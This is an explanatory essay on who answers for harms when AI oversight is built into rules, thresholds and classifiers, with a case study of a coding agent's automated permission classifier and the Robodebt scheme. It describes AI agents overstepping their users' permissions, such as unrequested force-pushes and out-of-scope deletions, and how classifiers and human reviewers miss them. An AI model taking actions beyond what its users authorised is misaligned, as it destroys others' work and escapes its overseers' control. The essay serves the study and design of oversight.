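# Accountability gaps when AI oversight is built into system architecture

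## What accountability requires, and what built-in oversight changes

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can change what it does or undo its effects. In its most familiar form, a reviewer approves or rejects individual outputs or actions. Organisations increasingly rely instead on built-in oversight, which consists of rules, automated checks, thresholds and escalation triggers (conditions under which the system must hand a case to a person) that people set before the system acts. This change moves the power to prevent harm from the reviewer to other people, and after a failure it can be unclear which of them must answer for it.

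Two hypothetical firms use AI to draft payments to their suppliers. At the first, a clerk compares every draft with its invoice, and no payment goes out until she approves it. At the second, software gives each draft a risk score between 0 and 100 and releases every payment that scores below 40. An analyst chose that threshold in March, after a test on the previous year's invoices. In November, the software releases a payment to a fraudster because it scored 31.

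If the clerk had let that payment through, her manager could have asked her why. Her answer might have been poor (perhaps she approved three hundred drafts that day and read few of them), but she would have made the decision. At the firm with the threshold, nobody saw the payment or decided on it, though four parties had some part in the loss. The analyst chose the threshold, and a vendor supplied the model that scored the payment 31. The operator, who runs the system day to day and handles its alerts and exceptions, spent November on the drafts that scored 40 or more. The finance director approved the arrangement based on the March test.

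### Answering to someone

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He proposed a narrow definition of it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor owes the forum an explanation and a justification of what they did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and its verdict may have consequences for the actor.

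The consequences need only be possible. Bovens includes them because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective at getting redress, and because forums sometimes reward actors. Consequences can include a fine, the forum's veto, or just having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

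This definition separates accountability from transparency and from other forms of control, which are easy to mistake for it. The payment firm may keep a perfect log of every score, but the log doesn't provide accountability until someone has to explain it to a forum that can object. Control, in Bovens's usage, covers every way of having power over conduct, including orders, incentives and laws that work in advance. Accountability is one form of control, and it works afterwards, through explanation. A threshold of 40 works in advance, holding payments back without anybody having to justify anything. The firm could therefore lower the threshold to 20 and add a second automated check without becoming more accountable.

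Definitions written for AI systems can blur this. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, starts from Bovens and keeps his questions about whom an actor is accountable to, against what standards and with what consequences. But it defines accountability as a "structured capacity of a sociotechnical system" to identify responsible actors, make them justify their choices and preserve traces of how outputs came about. That definition is useful to someone building such a system, but a firm could build the whole capacity and still have no forum that ever uses it.

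There can also be too many forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether the November payment was lawful, an auditor whether the firm's financial controls were adequate, and a professional body whether an accountant at the firm had met professional standards. Each applies its own criteria, so an account that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

### Responsibility, authority and liability

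Responsibility can mean a duty to prevent a harm (the forward-looking sense) or being the person to whom others attribute it (the backward-looking sense). A person can fulfil the duty and still have the harm attributed to them. The analyst, for example, may have carefully kept the threshold sensible, as was their duty, and still have lost the firm's money to a fraud that no reasonable check would have caught.

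Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think she still has something to answer for, because they separate answerability from blame. Someone who is answerable owes others their reasons. They may be able to justify what happened (there was no fault) or excuse it (there was a fault, but blame would be unfair), and blame comes into question only if they can do neither. On their view, a person has this duty to answer even without fault, so long as they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This position is contested in moral philosophy, where some accounts make answerability depend on whether the harm reflects the person's own judgement.

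Authority is the recognised power to set, change, override or stop something, and it does not reliably accompany either kind of responsibility. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists some of the mismatches: a person may have authority but limited information, may contribute expertise without authority, or may have to account for a process whose design they cannot alter.

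Legal liability is a separate question that depends on the jurisdiction, but it tends to stay with the organisation even when its staff have approved the AI's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that services loans and wrongly freezes customers' accounts after a human reviewer has approved each freeze. The book argues that under European and Indian data-protection law, the organisation remains accountable, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It offers this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its actions.

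### Gates, switches and limits set in advance

The clerk and the analyst both oversee an AI system, but the usual terms for their roles, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", are often used as if they meant the same thing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, and the person stands outside it and can prevent, modify or override the result. Baum and Laux compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. The two can look similar in practice, but they differ when the human does not respond. If the human falls asleep, a computer that needs approval (a gate) does nothing, while one that gives the human a short time to veto (a switch) goes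 ahead.

The clerk is a gate, but that doesn't necessarily make her much of a safeguard. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people who are systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who clicks without reading doesn't meet that definition, even if the process requires her click. As a gate, she is a working part of the process. She can also act as a check on it, but that is a separate role, and holding both invites conflicts of interest and a habit of trusting the system's proposals.

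A person on the loop can correct the system before, during or after operation. Someone who watches payments leave on a dashboard and can press a stop button corrects during operation, which Baum and Laux call synchronous. Someone who reads the week's log on Friday corrects afterwards (asynchronously). She cannot recall the payments, but she can change how the system treats next week's drafts. If the firm held all payments until a nightly check, the person checking them would still be correcting during operation, despite the delay, because she could act before any payment took effect.

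The analyst makes the correction before the system operates. Baum and Laux illustrate this anticipatory oversight with emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for any driver to step in. A driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance has still shaped what the car will do. Instead of asking whether a decision was acceptable, as someone correcting the system during or after operation would, a person who sets limits in advance asks, in Baum and Laux's words, "is the space of permissible decisions adequately constrained?"

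Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory correction from ordinary design by a combination of three features: it targets a live process, it concerns a particular deployment, and the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits in response. They consider the possibility of revision the most important, since a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is simply design. This is their reply to the fair objection that their account makes every engineer an overseer, because every design choice constrains what a system does later.

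In anticipatory oversight, therefore, people control an AI system by setting limits on its actions before it acts and revising those limits after inspection. Built-in oversight is the machinery they use to do this, such as the score, the threshold and the queue of held drafts. The machinery will keep running even if people stop setting and revising the limits.

The November payment is therefore an awkward case. The analyst could have revised the limit of 40, so she was in the right position. But if nobody had looked since March at the payments scoring below it, the firm had a limit and no inspection. Baum and colleagues treat unread records as a failure of oversight in itself, and they warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation documents its limits and schedules its inspections without changing anything the system does. They also explain why inspection has to cover patterns as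 well as single cases. In their running example, an AI secretary declines meetings on behalf of the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good local reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, which the head would never have wanted. Small fraudulent invoices, each scoring in the thirties, would likewise pass one by one, and the problem would show only in the pattern.

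The threshold also determines which payments the operator must approve. He is in the loop for a draft that scores 55, because the payment does not go out unless he releases it. He has no role in a draft that scores 31. His involvement in each payment therefore depends on a number that someone else chose.

The people who set limits on an AI system may work for different organisations. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The provider remains responsible for the system's design and updates over a longer period, which includes the deployer's cycle of setting limits, running the system and inspecting the results.

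### Many hands

Baum and colleagues build their account around a single "principal" who sets the limits, inspects the results and answers for them. They acknowledge that, without further work, the account does not extend to several people who share the oversight or to a principal that is itself an institution, which is the situation in most organisations.

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame the person at the top or everyone collectively. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He argued for judging each person individually, by whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in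 ignorance or under compulsion.

These tests go some way towards assigning responsibility at the payment firm. If the analyst had set the threshold at 30, the software would have held a draft that scored 31. Her choice was therefore a cause of the loss, although she never saw the payment. She may say that any other analyst would also have chosen 40. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that an organisation which accepts this excuse from one person must accept it from everyone, and then no one is responsible. She may also say that she did not know. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and rejects the defence that a particular mistake was unforeseeable if mistakes of that kind were probable. The useful question for her and the finance director is therefore whether they should have expected frauds to score in the thirties.

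Thompson concedes that this approach has limits, because in large failures the individual faults, even added together, often cannot account for the harm. One can then ask who could have redesigned the organisation and failed to, but the problem of many hands arises there too. Some of the designers have left. Others knew about the defect but lacked the power to fix it. The people with that power may not have known about it, though Thompson adds that they usually should have.

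AI increases the number of people who can shift responsibility to someone else. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, lists their possible explanations, all of which could be true. Designers can say that they built only an early framework, data scientists that they only selected the metrics, quality assurance that the system met its requirements, implementers that they followed protocol, management that it relied on expert advice, and operators that the system acted on its own.

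According to Bovens, a forum that faces such a line can proceed in four ways. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, so that it doesn't have to search for individuals. It can start with the highest official and leave that person to deal with subordinates. It can pick any member and make that member answer for the whole, which is quick and usually unfair. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach. This last approach also requires the most information about who did what. At the payment firm, the forum would need to know who chose the 40, on what evidence, and who was supposed to review it.

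### Four kinds of gap

When nobody fits the role of the responsible person, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, although some deny that such gaps are real. The term comes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it covers at least four different problems:

- A culpability gap, where no one is a fair target of blame. An automated driving system is involved in an avoidable crash that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented.
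- A moral accountability gap, where people cannot explain their own conduct to others. A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system helped to produce.
- A public accountability gap, where citizens get no explanation from public bodies. A government bases its decisions on a private company's software, which outsiders can hardly scrutinise.
- An active responsibility gap, where people are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager looks only at the technical benefits of an AI product.

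The first three gaps concern responsibility for past events, while the active responsibility gap concerns future ones. All four need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not fix the others. If the payment vendor made its model perfectly explainable, the analyst could say why the fraudulent draft scored 31, but it would still have been nobody's job to check the threshold.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also insist that none of this requires a machine that learns, since bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps before AI did. They describe public agencies where digital systems have moved much of the discretion case managers once used with individual citizens to the IT specialists who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. These people rarely meet the citizens concerned, and their work gets little public or legal scrutiny. This description closely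 fits built-in oversight. The payment firm made the same shift on a small scale when it replaced the clerk's judgement with the analyst's number.

For oversight purposes, an accountability gap is slightly wider than any of the four. It exists when nobody can properly answer for a harm, and also when the person who answers for it lacked the power to prevent it. If the firm disciplines the operator for the November payment, the gap will remain, because the operator lacked the power to prevent the payment.

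### Designers, operators and executives

The payment firm, like most organisations that use built-in oversight, has three layers of people. Designers set the rules, thresholds and defaults, and may work for either the vendor or the firm that uses the system. Operators run the system and handle its alerts and exceptions. Executives, meaning senior managers and board members, approve the deployment, the budget and the level of risk the organisation will accept.

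Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. They regard the first three as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. For laboratories, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ties responsibility to control over the action, knowledge or reasonable foreseeability of the risk, the capacity to prevent the harm, and the duties formally assigned to the person. Self-control and good intentions are mostly up to the individual, but an organisation can give or withhold the rest, namely authority, information and a duty the person knows about.

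Authority here means the power to change or stop the part of the system that caused the harm. Information has to arrive while using that power would still help. The person who holds the duty and those who will judge them both have to know about it. This is probably the easiest of the three requirements to overlook, because failing to meet it causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Organisational researchers use the term role ambiguity for uncertainty about what a post requires, what authority it carries and how its holder will be judged. The analyst had the authority to change the threshold of 40 and could have asked for a sample of the payments passing below it, but perhaps nobody had ever told her this was her job.

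## Why automated checks replace human reviewers: the case of coding agents

In about five months in 2026, a real product moved from the arrangement of the clerk in our imaginary payment firm to something like the analyst's, and its vendor published figures to justify the change. The product is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and uses network services on a developer's behalf. The developer can read the code it produces, but some of its actions leave no trace there. For example, a command can delete a database even though the code looks good, so a person or a program has to check the actions before they run.

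### From a prompt for every action to a default classifier

Claude Code originally stopped before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) to ask the developer for approval. She was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because neither could run without her approval. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was that she couldn't start a large task and walk away.

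Some developers avoided the permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Sandboxes are safe, but developers must reconfigure them whenever the agent needs a new capability. Other developers turned the permission checks off. Those who kept the prompts approved 93% of them, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

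That month Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option. In auto mode a second language model, the classifier, reviews an action before it runs and allows or blocks it. After a block, the agent usually tries another route. By August users were approving 97% of manual prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law. Users can still choose to approve each action themselves.

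Many developers had stopped approving every command before Anthropic introduced auto mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Auto mode added a check to those sessions, but it removed one for developers who had been reading every prompt.

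### Approval fatigue

Anthropic attributes the high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. The rates alone don't establish this, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, a figure the researchers suspect is too low, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained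 that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

Many developers who carefully review the code an agent writes still approve some of its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve some actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). Heavy users may both hear more of these stories and approve more prompts, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

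Part of the problem is the volume of work that agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. A reviewer with that much to read has to ration attention, and each additional request leaves less for the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that a reviewer who has been asked three hundred questions by the time a malicious action arrives is therefore more likely to approve it than one who has been asked five, despite nominally providing more oversight. The paper concludes that the safest rate of escalation is somewhere below asking about everything.

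Careful review only helps if the approval prompt gives the user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run all actions without asking for approval. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A reviewer who approves a routine-looking request to run a short script also approves whatever the script contains.

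### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out what reviewers catch. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

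The testers blocked the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both checks in series would have added very little over the classifier alone in this experiment.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but if the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, some of the drop reflects differences between testers. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers who had seen only a few prompts missed more than four in five dangerous commands. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts,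 or they may not have understood the commands.

Or the participants may not have cared much, because the codebase was not theirs and damage to its database would not have affected them. Developers guarding their own projects might do better, though the experiment does not show by how much. The study is also a company's evaluation of its own product, published to support a decision about that product. These limitations do not easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they are a reason not to assume that the 13.6% figure holds for human reviewers in general.

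Human reviewers did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving everyday matters such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually blocked slightly more of this overreach than an automated reviewer did, but the difference was too small to mean much with so few participants. Human review seems likely to work better when the requests are few and the reviewer understands them.

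Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. But a user who rejects a plan may just want a detail changed, and a high rejection rate doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

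Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as damage to a live production system, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the manual sessions would look worse even if the checking was equally good in both modes.

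The classifier did worst in an earlier test on harder cases. For the March release, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent, trying to be helpful, had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine, but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. An employee had refused some of the 52 actions, and others came to light afterwards, so the set includes actions that an attentive person caught. Anthropic concluded that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

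### Who decides what

Under manual approval, one person decided on each action as it came up. Auto mode splits that decision among several parties, most of whom do their part long before the action is proposed. The division below follows Anthropic's documentation for people who configure the product.

| Party | What it decides | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (Anthropic) | The classifier's fixed criteria, including how it interprets a user's consent; the built-in lists of blocked and permitted actions; the default mode | Customers can add to the lists or replace them, but cannot rewrite the fixed criteria |
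| Administrator | Which code repositories, internet domains and storage the classifier treats as trusted; organisation-wide rules and defaults; whether auto mode is available at all | Developers cannot remove these entries, but their own exceptions can override some of the organisation's blocks |
| User | The task; boundaries and approvals stated in conversation; personal permission rules; the mode for the session | The organisation's absolute bans apply whatever the user wants |
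| Classifier | Whether an action goes ahead when no rule has already settled the matter | Most file reads and ordinary edits inside the project run without its review |
| User, after repeated blocks | Whether to approve an action that the classifier has blocked | Control returns only after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session; customers cannot change these numbers |

Blocks are either absolute or ordinary. An absolute block holds regardless of what anyone says in the session, and by default it covers sending private data outside the organisation. An ordinary block covers destructive actions that a user might legitimately want, and the user can lift it by asking for exactly that action. For example, an explicit request to overwrite shared history is enough, but "clean up the repo" is too general.

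Administrators can also ban an action outright with a rule that applies before the classifier runs. Either they or the user can require a human decision for a particular kind of command and leave everything else automatic. Human review is therefore still available for any action that someone anticipates.

In an unattended session, there may be nobody to take back control. If the number of blocks reaches the limit in such a session, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

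### A force-push that nobody approved

The misses that Anthropic studied in March provide a case to work through using the table. A developer tells the agent to "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before they are merged into the main code. The agent decides to force-push, which replaces the history of the changes on the shared server with its own version. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the request to clean up as consent and lets the action through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier likewise identified the danger but misread the consent. Suppose the old history held the only copy of two days of a colleague's work.

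The developer could have prevented the loss by telling the agent not to push anything until she had looked, setting a rule that made every push wait for her, or leaving auto mode off. She also had the authority to stop the force-push itself, but she didn't know it was about to happen. Claude Code notifies the user and lists an action for review when the classifier blocks it, but runs allowed actions without alerting her first.

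The administrator could have prevented it more reliably by banning force-pushes across the organisation. That would also have stopped developers from force-pushing to tidy their own branches, which is common and usually harmless. He may well have decided against a ban because Anthropic's default list already blocks force-pushes, but the classifier misapplied that rule.

Anthropic wrote the criteria that the classifier misapplied. It had already published a description of this type of mistake, and said that it had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that didn't "cost more than it gains". So under Thompson's test, it could not claim that the error was unforeseeable. It could argue that every such system trades missed dangers against needless interruptions, that it chose a reasonable balance, and that it warned its customers. Choosing that balance is a value judgement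 as much as a technical one. Anthropic did not know about this particular branch or the colleague's two days of work.

The classifier made the decision that mattered, but it is the one party that cannot be held accountable for it. The handover in the last row of the table does not close this gap. Control returns to the user only after too many actions are blocked, so an agent whose harmful actions all get through never triggers it.

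When the colleague asks who is responsible for the lost work, the developer can truthfully say that the product was supposed to block force-pushes, the administrator that he relied on the same protection, and Anthropic that it advised people to review risky changes themselves.

With manual approval, the developer would have seen a prompt containing the words "force-push" before anything happened. Judging by the experiment, she would probably have approved it. Her colleague would still have lost the work, but everyone would have known whom to ask about it. Testers in the experiment approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the vendor could have named the person who approved each one. The classifier allowed only 116, and no person had decided on any of them. Auto mode was far better at detecting danger, but fewer of its remaining failures had an obvious person to answer for them.

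Those 910 names provided only limited accountability. A reviewer who clicked "approve" for the sixtieth time that afternoon can explain very little, and blaming her may be as unfair as blaming any operator for a system she cannot change. Her click still identifies who acted, which is the first thing an accountability forum asks.

Accountability can also improve without any gain in detection. The organisation could name one person as the owner of its list of trusted systems, keep a record of what the classifier allows, and have that person explain a sample of the record every month. The classifier would block no more commands than before, but someone would have to know how it was behaving. Few developers have the records this requires. Only 20% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit their agents' actions, while 57.9% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they wanted persistent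 records or audit logs.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checkers in Claude Code and two rival products on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling computing jobs. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions and blocked 37% of permitted ones. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's much better figure of 89%, because Anthropic tested plainly dangerous commands. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of each task vague, so an ordinary deletion might be wrong only because the files belonged to somebody else.

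Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A checker, human or automatic, could only have guessed at those rules. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could touch, in which environment and for which project. When Claude Code's checker reviewed the same actions with this sentence added, it missed 8% of the out-of-scope ones, down from 67% in a repeat of the original test, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The test included only 24 out-of-scope actions and results varied between repeats, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact percentages. When the agents redid the tasks from the beginning with the added sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action.

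This is the most useful result in the literature on these products for determining who could have prevented a harm. Most of the failures involved a missing decision about what the agent was allowed to do, which only a person in the organisation could make. Once somebody writes that decision down, the checker can apply it and a forum can question its author. The result is a best case, because the researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key. A real team has to work out its own limits, keep them up to date and notice any it has forgotten.

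People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action, and 14 less than the automated reviewer. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked.

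## What designers decide when they set rules, thresholds and defaults

Government agencies began moving away from case-by-case review decades before coding agents existed, when they wrote the rules for benefits, fines and taxes into software. Bovens and Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that this moved discretion, the freedom to choose how a rule applies, from the officials who dealt with citizens to the people who designed the systems.

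### From the counter to the software

One of their two cases is Dutch student grants. Officials once decided each application on what they knew of the student, and they knew many students personally. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could also pay for an education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Each time the agency automated a step, it had to standardise the earlier ones, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

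Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge who saw the case later could consider the circumstances. Then the government moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and fixed the fines. Cameras and a central computer took over most of the work. A driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might once have got a lower fine, but the new law did not allow it.

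Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Software settles the routine cases, while the staff build the systems, manage production or deal with questions and objections from the public. Vague terms in the law still have to be interpreted, and designers now do this. The designers of the student-grant system, for example, built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the algorithm, and a court later rejected that reading.

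An official who misread those rules would have affected only the students she dealt with, but the designers' reading applied to every student in the country. Bovens and Zouridis therefore treat translating law into software as a form of legislation, and they ask who holds the designers accountable for it. They don't want to bring back the old officials, because automated decisions don't depend on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car. Research they cite also found that decisions became legally sounder when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was partial, because officials relied on it too heavily.

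*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens submitted each year. Agencies had also linked their systems, so a designer's choice at the tax authority could affect what a different agency paid. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and proposed their own changes to the software. A manager had to approve each change, but the developers largely determined which ones the manager saw.

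Some researchers dispute that discretion has moved. Zouridis and colleagues also discuss a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff kept some freedom to interpret the rules and that automation had only concealed it. If so, both designers and operational staff may exercise discretion that the agency does not supervise.

### Choosing a threshold

Designers exercise this discretion even when they change only a number. In an invented example, an AI agent at a large company proposes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 would be harmful. The designer of the automated check can choose between two settings. Setting A misses 17% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, the same error rates Anthropic reported in March 2026 for Claude Code's classifier. Setting B, which is stricter, misses 7% of the harmful actions but wrongly blocks 8.5% of the harmless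 ones.

| Result per day | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed | 17 | 7 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 83 | 93 |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | about 400 | about 8,490 |
| Share of blocks that stop a real harm | about 17% | about 1% |

Moving from A to B prevents ten more harmful actions a day but causes about 8,090 more wrongful blocks, or 809 for each harm prevented. B is worth choosing only if the average harm it prevents is at least 809 times as bad as a wrongful block. If each wrongful block takes two minutes of an employee's time, employees lose about 27 working hours for each harm prevented. That would be worth it to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not to prevent a file from being misnamed.

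The answer also depends on how common harmful actions are, which the designer has to estimate. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, B would wrongly block only about 80 actions for each harm it prevented. B's advantage could also disappear in use. An operator who checks the blocked actions would find about one harmful action in every 92, and after a few days might release them without looking.

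The test results don't settle how bad a harm is compared with an interruption, or whose harm counts. Employees lose time when the system wrongly blocks an action, but the people harmed when it misses one may be customers. An engineer can make this choice alone in an afternoon, and the only record may be a number changed from 0.7 to 0.5 in a configuration file. Even if the file's history shows who changed the number, it won't show that she accepted 17 harmful actions a day, or whether anyone with authority over that risk agreed.

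### Robodebt

Defaults, which determine what happens when nobody acts, can matter more than thresholds. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, depended on a default. Its software was rule-based and did not use machine learning. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) describes a simple automated system that encoded its makers' assumptions.

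The central assumption was that people earn the same amount all year. Australian benefits depend on a recipient's actual income in each fortnight, which recipients reported themselves. The tax office often had employers' figures only for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread a person's annual pay evenly over 	the fortnights and compared the average with the income they had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the software inferred that the recipient had under-reported. The recipient could send evidence to dispute this, and if that failed, the department demanded repayment.

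A hypothetical worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The software averages her annual pay of $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so it calculates that she failed to report $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

The Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme and paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, later described this older practice in an overview published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Each year, compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact figures.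 Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

Smaller design choices made the figure harder to disprove. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some logged on and confirmed a correct annual earnings figure without being warned that the software would then average it.

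Averaging was the default for anyone who didn't reply. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect the default to apply in most cases. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging. Under Thompson's test, nobody involved could have called such errors unforeseeable.

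In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also warned that the averaging rule might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation, and he approved further work on that basis. But the officials who drafted the proposal for Cabinet left averaging out of it. They wrote that no legislation was necessary and that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme in March without being told about averaging, which was supposed to produce the savings.

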